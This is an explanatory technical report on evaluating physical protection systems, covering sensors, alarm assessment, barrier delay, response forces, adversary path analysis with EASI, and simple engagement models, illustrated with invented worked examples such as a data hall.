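Two sensors covering the same area can be set to raise an alarm when either responds or only when both do. Suppose each senses 90 percent of intruders, independently of the other, and produces ten harmless alarms a day. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the chance of sensing an intruder is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99, but the operator may get 20 harmless alarms a day. If both must respond, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but most of the harmless alarms disappear.

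The second arrangement is common in units that contain two sensors in one housing. Each sensor can then run at high sensitivity without overwhelming the operator with alarms. But one may best detect movement toward the unit and the other movement across its field of view, so an intruder rarely produces a strong signal in both. The IAEA suggests mounting the sensors separately, with overlapping coverage, where a site needs a higher probability of sensing.

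These calculations assume that the sensors are independent, but two identical sensors would not be. The same storm would trigger both, and a method that got an intruder past one would probably work on the other. Designers therefore prefer complementary sensors, which respond to different physical effects. A vibration sensor on the fence and a microwave beam behind it are a better pair than two vibration sensors.

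### Assessing the alarm

An alarm shows only that something has changed. Someone must then find out what caused it and, if it was a person, how many intruders there are and what they are carrying. US rules require the license holder to assess whether an alarm is genuine, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*.

The operator can assess an alarm by looking at video or sending a guard. Video is usually faster. A guard can still check when fog or a fault makes the camera useless, but the intruder may have moved on before the guard arrives. Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), a set of training slides, includes a curve in which P_D falls as the time between alarm and assessment grows.

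Cameras require a similar compromise between cost and speed. One camera that pans, tilts and zooms can cover four or five alarm zones, but it will probably be pointing elsewhere when an alarm begins, and it can't show two zones at once. A fixed camera with a recorder can replay the seconds before the alarm, which may show the cause immediately. The IAEA prefers fixed cameras for assessment and considers movable ones useful for following an intruder afterward.

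Resolution limits how much each camera can cover. The IAEA suggests about 25 pixels per meter to notice that an object is present, 125 to tell a person from an animal, and 250 to identify an individual. A camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide can therefore cover a width of about 77, 15 or 8 meters, respectively. If it covers 70 meters of fence, it may show that something is there but not whether it is a person or a deer. Compression, a poor monitor or uneven lighting can make the picture worse, so testers need to judge it on the operator's screen and at night. Warning signs in maintenance records include lamps that stay broken for weeks and repeated repairs to the same camera.

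A large nuclear site may have several hundred cameras and sensors, so the software in its central alarm station (the room where operators monitor alarms) has to rank simultaneous alarms by importance. The station is also a single point of failure. The IAEA recommends a second station in a different place and regular tests of whether it can take over.

### Entry control and searches

Entry control has to let hundreds of people through every day while stopping the few who have no right to enter. It can check something a person has (a badge) or knows (a PIN), or a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The IAEA considers a photo badge that a guard checks by eye to be the least secure common credential. Requiring a PIN as well makes a lost badge harder to misuse, but an employee can give both to someone else, which is harder to do with a fingerprint.

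Biometric readers sometimes accept people they should reject and reject people they should accept. A stricter setting reduces the first error but increases the second, a trade-off similar to setting the sensitivity of a fence sensor. If 500 employees each pass a reader four times a day and it wrongly rejects 1 percent of attempts, guards have to deal with 20 wrongful rejections a day and may start waving people through. Some people can't use a given reader at all, so the site also needs an alternative that is at least as secure.

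Entry searches are mainly for weapons, explosives and tools, and exit searches are for the asset. Walk-through detectors can screen large numbers of people quickly, and guards then resolve alarms with hand-held detectors or by hand searches. Exits at nuclear sites may have both radiation and metal detectors, because a thief might shield the nuclear material with metal. Vehicles are hard to search thoroughly, so it is often simplest to keep them outside.

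Entry control records can show when people have stopped following procedures. If the same badge enters twice without leaving, its owner may have lent it to someone or followed a colleague out without using the reader. Alarms for doors held open may cluster at shift changes. An exit detector that has raised no alarms for a month may be switched off.

### Protecting the alarm signal

A sensor is useless if its alarm never reaches the operator. Aragon and colleagues therefore list the probability that the alarm is transmitted as a separate measure, alongside the probabilities of sensing and assessment. If a cable fails unnoticed, P_D is zero for every sensor that depends on it.

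Line supervision continuously monitors the connection and raises an alarm if someone cuts, disconnects, short-circuits or bypasses it. Tamper switches raise an alarm when someone opens a sensor housing or junction box. The IAEA recommends keeping cables inside the protected area where possible and encrypting sensitive data on any that run outside it. It advises against wireless links for the most sensitive systems because attackers could jam or falsify the signals.

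Communication faults are usually maintenance problems, but a site that always leaves them until Monday has no working detection in the affected zone over the weekend. An evaluator can check for this by matching each fault or tamper alarm to a work order and a guard's report.

### Measuring barrier delay

Testers can measure a barrier's delay by building a copy and timing a team as it breaks through. They first have to define success, which for a wall might be an opening large enough for a person with equipment. For a vehicle barrier, the IAEA counts an attempt as successful if the vehicle gets through and still works, or if it gets past after someone has removed, bridged or breached the barrier.

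The result depends on the tools in the threat definition, which can even change the ranking of two barriers. Take two invented ones:

| Barrier | Delay with hand tools | Delay with power tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 seconds | 60 seconds |
| B | 200 seconds | 150 seconds |

Barrier A is twice as good against hand tools and less than half as good against power tools. Buying A for its 400 seconds is a mistake if the official adversary carries power tools. Using both barriers may be better than doubling either, since different materials can force the adversary to bring different tools. Similarly, two separate concrete walls delay an intruder longer than one wall of the same total thickness, because the intruder has to move the tools forward and start again.

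Each vehicle barrier is designed for a certain vehicle weight, speed and angle of impact. A vehicle's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the speed reduces the energy to a quarter. Sharp turns in the road before a gate force vehicles to slow down, and may therefore add more protection than a stronger gate.

A wall delays an intruder only as long as its weakest opening does, and maintenance staff may unintentionally create a weak opening by, for instance, replacing a heavy door with a lighter one or cutting a hole for a new pipe. The delay listed in the security plan is then longer than the wall actually provides. Checking work orders for doors, walls and ventilation is a good way to find such changes.

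### Why delay times don't simply add up

Analysts traditionally calculate total delay by adding the times for all the tasks on a path. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, criticize this method, which Sandia itself had used. They argue that it takes little account of uncertainty or the efficiency people lose to stress and performing one task after another. Analysts also tend to use worst-case times for a highly capable adversary, which can make the required system too expensive.

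Suppose an intruder has to get through three barriers. Each takes 120 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the times are independent and roughly normal. The total time averages 360 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(30² + 30² + 30²), or about 52 seconds.

If the responders need 350 seconds, about 42 percent of intruders would get through before they arrived, even though the barriers' average delays add up to ten seconds more than that. An analyst might instead use a fast time for each barrier, such as 71 seconds, which only 5 percent of attempts would beat. Three of these add up to about 212 seconds, but only about 0.2 percent of intruders would beat that total, because they would have to be very fast three times in a row. Five percent would beat a total of about 275 seconds, so an owner who relied on the 212-second figure might pay for an extra minute of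 delay without needing it.

Treating the three barrier times as independent is again a strong assumption, because a skilled team is likely to be fast at every barrier. If the times were perfectly correlated, the sum of the fast times would be correct rather than too cautious. Fatigue helps the defender by slowing the attackers. If it makes the second barrier take 10 percent longer and the third 20 percent longer, the average total rises from 360 to 396 seconds. Rivera and colleagues discuss multipliers for fatigue and similar factors, including noise, poor lighting, extreme temperatures and task switching.

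The method produces a probability distribution for the total time instead of a single number. Since few tests exist for most barriers, it uses Bayesian statistics, which combine an initial judgment (the prior) with whatever data are available. In a simplified example, experts expect a barrier to take 150 seconds, and the analyst gives that judgment the weight of one test. Three real tests then average 110 seconds, so the new estimate is (150 + 3 × 110) / 4 = 120 seconds. If the experts had expected 210 seconds, the new estimate would be 135 seconds.

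That difference is the main weakness of the approach. With so few tests, the result depends partly on which experts are chosen and how much weight they get. But the older method also relies on judgment when an analyst picks a worst-case time, and that judgment is harder to see. With a distribution, the owner can also estimate how likely the responders are to arrive in time, which isn't possible with a single total.

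### Placing delay near the target

A barrier around the target delays intruders whichever way they come. It is also shorter than a barrier around the whole site, so the owner can spend more on each meter. If the site perimeter is 1,200 meters long and the walls around the target room are 24 meters long, the owner can spend 50 times as much per meter on the room for the same total. Intruders who have to leave their vehicle outside must carry their tools to the barrier, and a narrow corridor leaves little space to use them. Delay near the target is also more likely to come after an alarm, when it can give responders time to arrive.

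Some delay farther out is still useful. A fence just behind a sensor keeps the intruder on camera longer, which makes a correct assessment more likely.

Barriers near the target can get in the way of daily work. If a heavy door takes a minute to open and staff use it 50 times a day, they will be tempted to prop it open. One partial solution is a barrier that appears only during an attack, such as dense smoke or foam. It must work when needed, must not go off during maintenance, and could endanger people in confined spaces. The IAEA considers such barriers more useful in combination with solid ones than on their own, and possibly more effective against theft than sabotage.

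A door that a thief destroys on the way in adds no delay on the way out. An owner who counts the door's delay in both directions will overestimate the time available to catch the thief.

### On-site and off-site responders

Responders may be stationed on site or come from outside, usually the police. Guards who check badges and watch alarms are not necessarily responders, because responders must be ready to move, communicate and stop the adversary described in the threat definition.

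An on-site force responds quickly and knows the buildings, but it is expensive. One position staffed around the clock requires 168 hours of work a week. If each employee is available for 36 of these after leave and training, the site needs 4.7 employees per position, or about 37 to keep eight responders on duty. Police cost the site much less and may eventually send more people, but they may be busy elsewhere, and few of them will know the site. Some owners keep a small force on site to delay attackers until the police arrive.

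Response time includes much more than travel. The on-site column below breaks down the 270 seconds from the earlier example. The figures in both columns are invented.

| Step | On-site force (seconds) | Off-site police (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator confirms the alarm | 30 | 30 |
| Operator reaches the responders and explains the situation | 30 | 90 |
| Responders collect equipment and set off | 70 | 60 |
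| Responders travel to the site or building | 110 | 600 |
| Guards admit and brief them | 0 | 120 |
| Responders take up positions | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 960 |

If the owner measured only travel time, the on-site force would seem to need less than two minutes to respond. The table also shows where time is easiest to save. Keeping equipment next to the responders might save 40 seconds, and giving the police floor plans and a contact at the gate might save a minute or more.

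Each step can also fail. Besides times, the 2013 slides from Sandia National Laboratories list the probability that the message gets through and the probability that responders go to the right place. If these are 0.95 and 0.9, both steps succeed in only about 86 percent of responses. An operator can repeat a garbled message, so Whitehead and colleagues show the probability of valid communication as varying with time.

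Buildings can block signals from hand-held radios, and adversaries can jam them, so the site needs more than one means of communication. Radio logs and drill records may show long gaps between the alarm and the first call, or repeated failures in the same basement. Drills can understate response times if the responders knew about the drill and were already wearing their equipment, or if the clock stopped when the first person arrived instead of when enough people were in position.

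### Denial and containment

A denial strategy aims to stop adversaries before they can act on the target. Containment allows a thief to reach the target but not to leave with it. Protecting against sabotage requires denial, because the damage is done before the saboteur tries to leave.

Containment gives responders more time. At the invented site, responders need 270 seconds after an alarm at the inner door, but a saboteur needs only 240 to finish, so the alarm comes 30 seconds too late. A thief who also needs 240 seconds to get through the door and remove a part of the machine must then walk back down the corridor (30 seconds), cross the yard (60) and climb the fence (30), which makes 360 seconds in total. The responders can still catch the thief, who would be leaving the building by the time they arrive. They would therefore have to go to the exits instead of the machine, with enough people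 to cover every way out.

This makes containment attractive for heavy objects in a building with few exits. It is risky when the target could attract both thieves and saboteurs, because responders who wait outside for a thief may give a saboteur time to finish. If they can't tell which they are facing, they have to plan for denial. Containment also depends on the thief having to carry the asset out, which isn't true of data that someone can transmit.

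The strategy has to match the orders responders receive. In drills, they may run to the alarm out of habit, even though the plan sends them to the exits. Response times alone would not reveal this mistake, but comparing responders' positions in drill records with the plan would.

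## Calculating whether intruders would be interrupted in time

The site with the locked machine room had only one path to its target, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to calculate P_I. Most real sites have many paths, and path analysis estimates P_I for each. The IAEA defines a path as a time-ordered series of adversary actions, with the place where each happens. If P_I is too low on the most vulnerable path, the IAEA considers the whole design inadequate. Analysts use detection probabilities and delay times as inputs, taking them from tests where available and from expert judgment otherwise.

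In a hypothetical example, the owner of a data hall wants to stop thieves from removing storage drives. Thieves can come over the front fence, cross open ground and force the building door, or they can come through a gate to the loading dock and force the dock door. A wall separates the dock yard from the rest of the grounds, so thieves can't switch routes before reaching the building. Both routes then follow the same corridor to the same hall door.

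### Drawing the paths

An adversary sequence diagram (ASD) reduces a site to a stack of areas, with a layer of protection between each area and the next. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a lesson from a Sandia training course, builds one in these steps:

1. Divide the site into adjacent areas, from off site to the target.
2. For each layer between two areas, list every element someone could go through, over or under, such as doors, gates, fences, walls and ducts.
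3. Add the target, with the detection and delay that apply to the theft or sabotage itself.
4. Merge elements that join the same two areas and perform equally well, and drop layers that offer little protection.
5. Give each element a code, and connect it to the areas on either side.
6. Enter the detection and delay values for each element.

The diagram for the data hall is small:

| | Front route | Dock route |
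|---|---|---|
| Area | Off site | Off site |
| Layer | Fence | Dock gate |
| Area | Open ground | Dock yard |
| Layer | Building door | Dock door |
| Area | Corridor | Corridor |
| Layer | Hall door | Hall door |
| Area | Data hall | Data hall |
| Target | Storage | Storage |

An analyst lists the paths by combining one element from each layer in every possible way. The wall leaves only two combinations here, but the sample facility in the Sandia lesson has five layers with two, three, three, two and two elements, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 paths. If one wall of the target enclosure also borders an outer area, an intruder can skip a layer. Rodriguez draws this as a "jump", and it adds 18 paths to the sample facility.

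A thief can combine each way in with each way out, so the number of paths is squared, and 72 becomes 5,184. The owner of the data hall can avoid this by aiming to interrupt thieves before they have removed the drives. Rodriguez describes this as the more conservative goal, and it requires analyzing only the entry paths.

An ASD gives the area between a fence and a building's doors a single crossing time, either the average or the shortest, even if one door is much closer to the fence than another. Overlooking an element is a more serious problem, because no P_I is calculated for a path that isn't in the diagram. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), a report by Sandia and the NRC, advises modelers to include routes through areas that staff avoid because of radiation, since the official adversary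 is assumed not to care about health effects that aren't immediately incapacitating.

### The simple rule

The front path has these invented values. Detection, if it happens, comes at the start of a task.

| Task | P_D | Seconds it takes | Seconds left when it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0.5 | 10 | 390 |
| Cross open ground | 0 | 30 | 380 |
| Force the building door | 0.7 | 60 | 350 |
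| Walk down the corridor | 0.5 | 20 | 290 |
| Force the hall door | 0.9 | 90 | 270 |
| Remove the storage | 0.9 | 180 | 180 |

Responders need 300 seconds. An alarm at the building door leaves 350 and an alarm in the corridor only 290, so the building door is the critical detection point (CDP). The simple rule already used for the machine room can be written as:

P_I = 1 − Π(1 − P_D,i), for each detection point i up to the CDP

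The symbol Π means the terms are multiplied together. For the front path, P_I = 1 − (0.5 × 1 × 0.3) = 0.85.

The rule needs no software, and analysts can simplify it further. Snell (2014), in slides for a Sandia course, takes the lowest P_D and the shortest delay in each layer, even if they belong to different elements, and treats them as one path. That path may not exist, but no real path through the same layers can have a lower P_I under the simple rule. The analyst therefore has to examine the real paths only if this P_I is too low.

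Replacing the numbers with words such as "low" is riskier. In one common scheme, the score for several chances of detection is the highest individual score. Snell gives the example of six layers, each with a 0.35 probability of detection, which the scheme rates "low" as a group even though the chance that at least one detects the intruders is 0.92. As a rule of thumb, the verbal and numerical methods may disagree once there are more than three or four layers.

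The numerical rule also has a weakness, because it gives full credit for an alarm before the CDP and none for an alarm after it. An alarm at the building door, with 50 seconds to spare, counts in full, while one in the corridor, ten seconds too late on average, doesn't count at all. In practice, thieves' and responders' times vary, so the corridor alarm would often be early enough and the building door alarm would often be too late.

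### EASI

Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), Sandia's method for calculating P_I on one path, replaces the cliff with a slope. Every alarm counts, weighted by the chance that responders arrive in time after it. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the mathematics. In the notation used here:

P_I = Σ P_D,i × P_C × P(R|A_i) × Π(1 − P_D,j × P_C), for each j before i

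P_C is the chance that the alarm is communicated to the responders. P(R|A_i) is the chance that they arrive in time, given an alarm at point i. The last product is the chance that no earlier alarm got through, so each term covers the case where the first alarm to get through comes at point i. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities can be added.

The method treats the thief's remaining time and the response time as independent and normally distributed. The difference between them is then also normal, which gives

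P(R|A_i) = Φ((mean time remaining − mean response time) / combined standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the variances of the response and all the remaining tasks.

Some later versions of the formula leave out P_C when calculating the chance of getting past an earlier sensor. An event tree published by JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, uses 1 − P_D, so if a guard's message fails to get through after the first alarm, later alarms can't alert the responders. In the original, each new alarm is another chance to reach them. Bennett and Sasser's worked example confirms that the original includes P_C, because the printed answer of 0.3518 comes out only if P_C is in the product. The two versions agree when P_C is 1. If P_C were 0.9 at the data hall, the original would give 0.67 for the front path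 and the other version 0.63.

With P_C at 1 and every standard deviation at 30 percent of its mean, the front path works out as follows:

| First alarm | Chance that it comes here | Average time to spare (seconds) | Combined standard deviation (seconds) | Chance that responders arrive in time | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.500 | 90 | 110 | 0.79 | 0.396 |
| Building door | 0.350 | 50 | 110 | 0.68 | 0.236 |
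| Corridor | 0.075 | −10 | 109 | 0.46 | 0.035 |
| Hall door | 0.068 | −30 | 108 | 0.39 | 0.026 |
| Storage | 0.007 | −120 | 105 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

The contributions add up to about 0.69, well below the simple rule's 0.85. Thieves are almost always detected, since the chances in the second column add up to more than 0.999, but responders do not always arrive in time. Even after an alarm at the fence, the earliest possible, their chance of arriving in time is only 0.79, so no improvement in sensors could raise P_I on this path above that.

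The gap between the two results depends on how much the times vary. If the standard deviations were 10 percent of the means instead of 30, EASI would give 0.86, practically the same as the simple rule's result. The 30 percent figure is a convention in Sandia's training material, and an owner with good records of response drills may be able to replace it with a more accurate one.

(Bennett and Sasser's calculators could not easily evaluate Φ, so the programs used the approximation e^(1.7z) / (1 + e^(1.7z)), where z is the number in the brackets after Φ. It gives 0.70 for the front path instead of 0.69.)

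### Finding the most vulnerable path

On the dock route, the gate has a P_D of 0.2 and takes 10 seconds, and the dock door has a P_D of 0.4 and takes 30. The corridor, hall door and storage are the same as before. A thief needs 330 seconds in total and still has 320 to go at the dock door, which is the CDP. The simple rule gives a probability of interruption of 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.52, and EASI gives 0.50. The dock route is the most vulnerable path, so its probability of interruption is used for the whole system.

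The next table compares some changes the owner could make.

| Design | Front path, simple rule | Front path, EASI | Dock path, simple rule | Dock path, EASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Perfect sensor at the storage | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 60 seconds of delay before the first sensor | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Dock door's P_D raised from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
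| 60 more seconds of delay at the storage | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Response 60 seconds faster | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A better sensor at the storage adds less than 0.001 on either path, because an alarm there nearly always comes too late. Delay before the first sensor adds nothing, as with the second fence at the machine-room site.

An extra minute of delay at the storage moves the CDP inward to the hall door, so the door's P_D of 0.9 now counts. This raises the simple rule's results for the two paths to 0.99 and 0.98. Those figures are too optimistic, because an alarm at the hall door leaves 330 seconds on average, only 30 more than responders need, and they would be late about 40 percent of the time. EASI gives 0.69 for the improved system, which an owner might accept for some assets but probably not for this one.

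The two methods also disagree about how much a better sensor at the dock door would help. Under the simple rule, it nearly solves the problem, and the front becomes the most vulnerable path. Under EASI, it improves the dock path by only 0.07, and that path remains the weaker one, because an alarm at the dock door leaves responders just 20 seconds to spare. The simple rule is most misleading when the CDP has a thin margin, as it will in many designs, because an owner who adds delay until the rule gives a good result has no reason to add more.

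Shortening the response time raises the chance of interruption slightly more than adding the same amount of delay. Part of the difference comes from assuming that standard deviations are proportional to means, so a shorter response also varies less, while lengthening the intruders' task at the storage adds variation.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) shows a similar pattern in an exercise where students analyze a sabotage attempt at a hypothetical reactor. With a response time of 146 seconds, EASI gives a P_I of 0.54 (the simple rule would give about 0.81). Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises P_I to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 0.99. When the students next add a vibration sensor to a fence, P_I stays at 0.99. The sensor would have looked much more useful if they had added it first, so the value of an upgrade depends on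 what the owner has already done.

In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur passes three sensors with detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.97 and 0.97. The last sensor triggers six seconds before the saboteur finishes, but responders need four minutes to arrive, so that sensor alone would give a probability of interruption (P_I) of about 10⁻¹⁸. Raising the first sensor's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the overall P_I from 0.35 to 0.75. Keeping the original sensors but cutting the response time to two minutes increases it to 0.91.

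Owners can also use the CDP to decide where to test. Shull (2021), in *Selection Optimization of Testing Analysis*, gives priority to testing at the CDP and warns that the results are likely to move it. If drills at the data hall showed a response time of 360 seconds, the front path's CDP would move out to the fence.

### From pocket calculators to multi-path software

Bennett (1977) presented EASI as a simple method for a programmable pocket calculator, and warned that its usefulness depends on the user's ability to identify the important attack sequences and find realistic data for them. The 1978 programs handled up to 25 tasks and stored the inputs, so an analyst could change one value and recalculate without re-entering the rest. This made it practical to find out which values matter most, which is arguably more useful than the P_I itself.

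A personal computer version followed in 1985. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* says the program evaluates a single path, and recommends examining every path at a simple facility and using a global model at a complex one. Sandia already had a global model, Safeguards Automated Facility Evaluation (SAFE), but it ran on mainframes at government laboratories. According to Byrum and colleagues, site staff found it hard to get access, and its users were mostly security experts who worked with the laboratories.

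The ASD made the search for paths small enough for ordinary computers, because a stack of layers has far fewer routes than a detailed floor plan. Sandia's first program for analyzing ASDs, PANL, still ran on a mainframe. *SEAPATH, a Microcomputer Code for Evaluating Physical Security Effectiveness* (Key, Darby and Simpkins, 1986) describes a version for microcomputers, and Sandia used its algorithm in a program called SAVI. Snell's *Path ANalysis* describes a later PANL for training courses, which generates each path through the diagram, applies EASI to it and keeps the path with the lowest P_I. A computer can do this almost instantly for 72 paths.

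In the mid-1980s, the US Department of Energy began requiring its sites to demonstrate that their protection worked, and it needed something more complete. It paid for a package, ASSESS, first released in 1989, which found the ten paths with the lowest P_I for several types of adversary. A separate model then estimated P_N for those paths. Analysts reviewed the results and sometimes corrected them by hand. Keeping ten paths instead of one is sensible because the path with the lowest P_I may not have the lowest P_E if responders would be at a greater disadvantage on another path.

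ATLAS, which the department adopted in the early 2000s, also identifies key protection elements, which are those whose failure or poor enough performance would alone reduce P_E to an unacceptable level. The storage is a candidate at the improved data hall because both paths depend on its extra minute of delay. According to Sandia National Laboratories, its current tool, PathTrace, finds the quickest, the stealthiest and the most vulnerable paths and gives the P_I and CDP for each.

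Software can search thousands of paths, but it can't detect that a door is missing from the model. In the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), an expert panel convened for the regulator similarly found that security simulation software could help with decisions about risk, depending on the competence of its users and the integrity of the software and data. The simple calculations remain useful for screening. The IAEA points out that if a timeline shows responders cannot arrive in time, there is no need to simulate the fight in detail.

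### Letting the critical detection point vary

EASI allows for variation in times but treats each P_D as exact. Researchers have tried to improve on this with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions. This gives a range of P_I values instead of one.

JAEA ran 5,000 simulated trials of an attack past ten barriers at a hypothetical nuclear facility to estimate the spread in P_I, the probability of interruption. Its model derives P_D, the probability of detection, from the strength of a sensor's signal compared with background noise, and uses a separate distribution for human error in communication. An owner could use such a spread to estimate how often P_I might fall below a requirement, though the inputs in this study were also hypothetical.

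*Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, a more recent study by Ozkutuk and Chirayath, also lets the adversary's plan and the CDP change from one trial to the next. They simulated 100,000 attacks on a hypothetical research institute for each combination of five adversary strategies and four levels of insider help, with a mean response time of 700 seconds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of P_I when P_D follows a normal distribution.

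| Adversary's strategy | No insider | Insider removes one element's detection and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of path | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Rushing, with no attention to detection | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |
| Covert, with no attention to delay | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Deep penetration, a mix of rushing and covert | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| Most vulnerable path, with full knowledge of the system | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

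Without an insider, an adversary with complete knowledge of the system did only three percentage points better than one choosing a path at random. This suggests that the facility's paths were fairly well balanced. The data hall's two paths differ by 19 percentage points under EASI, so knowledge of the system would help an adversary much more there.

Ozkutuk and Chirayath tried normal, uniform and Poisson distributions for P_D, and the choice made little difference to the means. A Poisson distribution normally describes counts of events, though, not probabilities. They also compared P_I with the cost of detection equipment and found no linear relationship. Equipment costing about $19,000 could give a P_I of 0.98, while equipment costing $28,000 could give either 0.98 or 0.6, depending on what was bought. The prices are rough, since they are suppliers' list prices multiplied by five to allow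 for nuclear-grade equipment, but the result is consistent with the data hall example, in which a perfect sensor has no benefit if it is in the wrong place.

The journal version, *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2026), reports that P_I varies more when the CDP can move than when it is fixed. Its sensitivity analysis identifies insiders and variation in the response force as important. Both papers criticize EASI for assuming a fixed CDP. This criticism applies better to the simple rule, since the EASI equation has no CDP and gives some credit to every alarm. The simulations add uncertainty about P_D and a range of adversary behavior. For the data hall, EASI already implies that an alarm as late as the hall door would be early enough in 39 percent of attempts, and that even an alarm at the fence would be too late in 21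 percent.

None of these studies compared its results with real attacks or exercises. A wider distribution may reflect the uncertainty better than a single number, but it is only as realistic as the ranges the modelers chose.

### Where the calculation can mislead

Both the simple rule and EASI assume that sensors succeed or fail independently. Suppose two sensors each detect 90 percent of intruders on clear nights and 10 percent on stormy ones, and half of all nights are stormy. Each has an average P_D of 0.5, so the usual calculation gives a 0.75 chance that at least one detects an intruder. The true average is 0.59, because the chance is 0.99 on clear nights and 0.19 on stormy ones. An adversary who can wait for a storm faces only a 0.19 chance of detection. Analysts can account for this by calculating P_I separately for bad weather, maintenance shutdowns and other conditions that affect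 several sensors at once, and using the lowest result.

EASI also assumes that task times are independent. If the thieves' times on the front path were perfectly correlated, P_I would fall from 0.69 to 0.65. The error could be larger if the attackers interfered with the response, for instance by blocking a road, because EASI treats the response time as independent of their actions.

Normal distributions are convenient but may not be right for task times. Bennett and Sasser justify them with the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal. The approximation works best when no single quantity dominates. On the front path, removing the storage accounts for 71 percent of the variance in the thieves' total time, so the total is approximately normal only if the time for that task is. Task times may well be lopsided, with most attempts close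 to a typical time and a few taking very long because a tool breaks. Some attempts also fail, which a normal distribution can't represent. Sandia's risk-informed timeline tool, which Byrum and colleagues describe, therefore gives each task a chance of success as well as a range of times.

Using single values for the inputs hides how uncertain they may be. If the building door's P_D could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, EASI gives a P_I between 0.67 and 0.72 for the front path, so more tests of that sensor would hardly be worth paying for. But P_I would fall to 0.50 if the mean response time turned out to be 360 seconds instead of 300, so the owner should spend the money on timing the responders. Byrum and colleagues suggest reporting results with a level of confidence, and give the invented example of a P_E that has a 50 percent chance of being at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance of being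 at least 0.75.

The adversary's ability to change tactics is harder to model, because an analyst usually gives each task one P_D and one duration, which describe one way of doing it. Careful thieves might spend 40 seconds at the fence instead of 10, lowering P_D from 0.5 to 0.2, and 150 seconds at the building door instead of 60, lowering P_D from 0.7 to 0.3. If they continue as before from the corridor onward, EASI gives a P_I of 0.64. Stealth seems to help them only a little, because moving slowly gives responders more time after an early alarm.

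But thieves who realize they have been noticed no longer have a reason to be quiet. If they work carefully until an alarm and then as fast as possible, they keep the slow approach's low detection probabilities and need only the fast approach's times after the alarm. P_I is then 0.55. They get both advantages because time spent before detection doesn't count against them.

A cautious analyst can therefore combine the lowest P_D for each task with the shortest time, even though no single tactic achieves both. This gives the same 0.55, which may be too pessimistic for thieves who don't notice the alarm, or who can't work faster because they brought only quiet tools. Experts can examine such details in a scenario analysis, where they work through a particular attack step by step, but only for a few attacks at a time.

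## Estimating whether the responders would stop the attack

Responders who arrive in time still have to stop the attack. *Application of Sandia Physical Protection Methods* (Pavlakos, Chapman and colleagues, 1981) analyzes an example fuel facility where five guards with shotguns face three intruders. For thieves who break into a vault and leave with the material, the probability of interruption (P_I) was 0.99, but the probability of neutralization (P_N) was only 0.30, so system effectiveness (P_E) was also 0.30. Seven guards with semiautomatic weapons would raise P_N to 0.99 and P_E to 0.98. For intruders heading to a warehouse on the same site, P_E would be only 0.48 even with the seven guards, because P_I on that path was 0.48.

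P_N is the share of fights the responders would win if the same fight were repeated a very large number of times. Whitehead and colleagues count a fight as won if the adversaries die, are captured, or give up and flee. They note that there is no accepted standard method for calculating P_N.

The easiest method is to ask an expert. The answer is hard to verify, and if two experts disagree, the method gives no way to tell which of them is right. Some analysts structure the judgment by rating each link in the chain. In the method shown in training slides from ORNL, a US national laboratory, the analyst rates detection, assessment, engagement and neutralization in words and gives each step of the attack the lowest of the four ratings. This works well when one link is much weaker than the rest. But if each link has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 0.41, while the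 lowest rating reflects only the 0.8.

### A simple engagement model

Suppose that everyone still in the fight is equally likely to remove the next opponent, whether by killing, wounding or capturing them. With r responders and a intruders left, the next person removed is an intruder with probability r / (r + a). This gives

P_N(r, a) = [r × P_N(r, a − 1) + a × P_N(r − 1, a)] / (r + a)

where P_N is 1 if no intruders are left and 0 if no responders are left. One against one gives 0.5. Two responders against one intruder win with probability (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.833, and three against one with probability 0.958. Three against two is then (3 × 0.958 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.775.

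| Responders | P_N against two intruders | P_N against three intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

At the data hall, EASI gave a P_I of 0.694 for the front path over the fence. If three responders face two thieves, P_E is 0.694 × 0.775, or about 0.54. Adding either 60 seconds of delay at the storage or a fourth responder would raise P_E to about 0.64. The dock path is more vulnerable, though, and one of these options helps more than the other there.

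| Design | P_E, front path | P_E, dock path |
|---|---|---|
| Three responders | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Three responders and 60 more seconds of delay | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Four responders | 0.64 | 0.46 |

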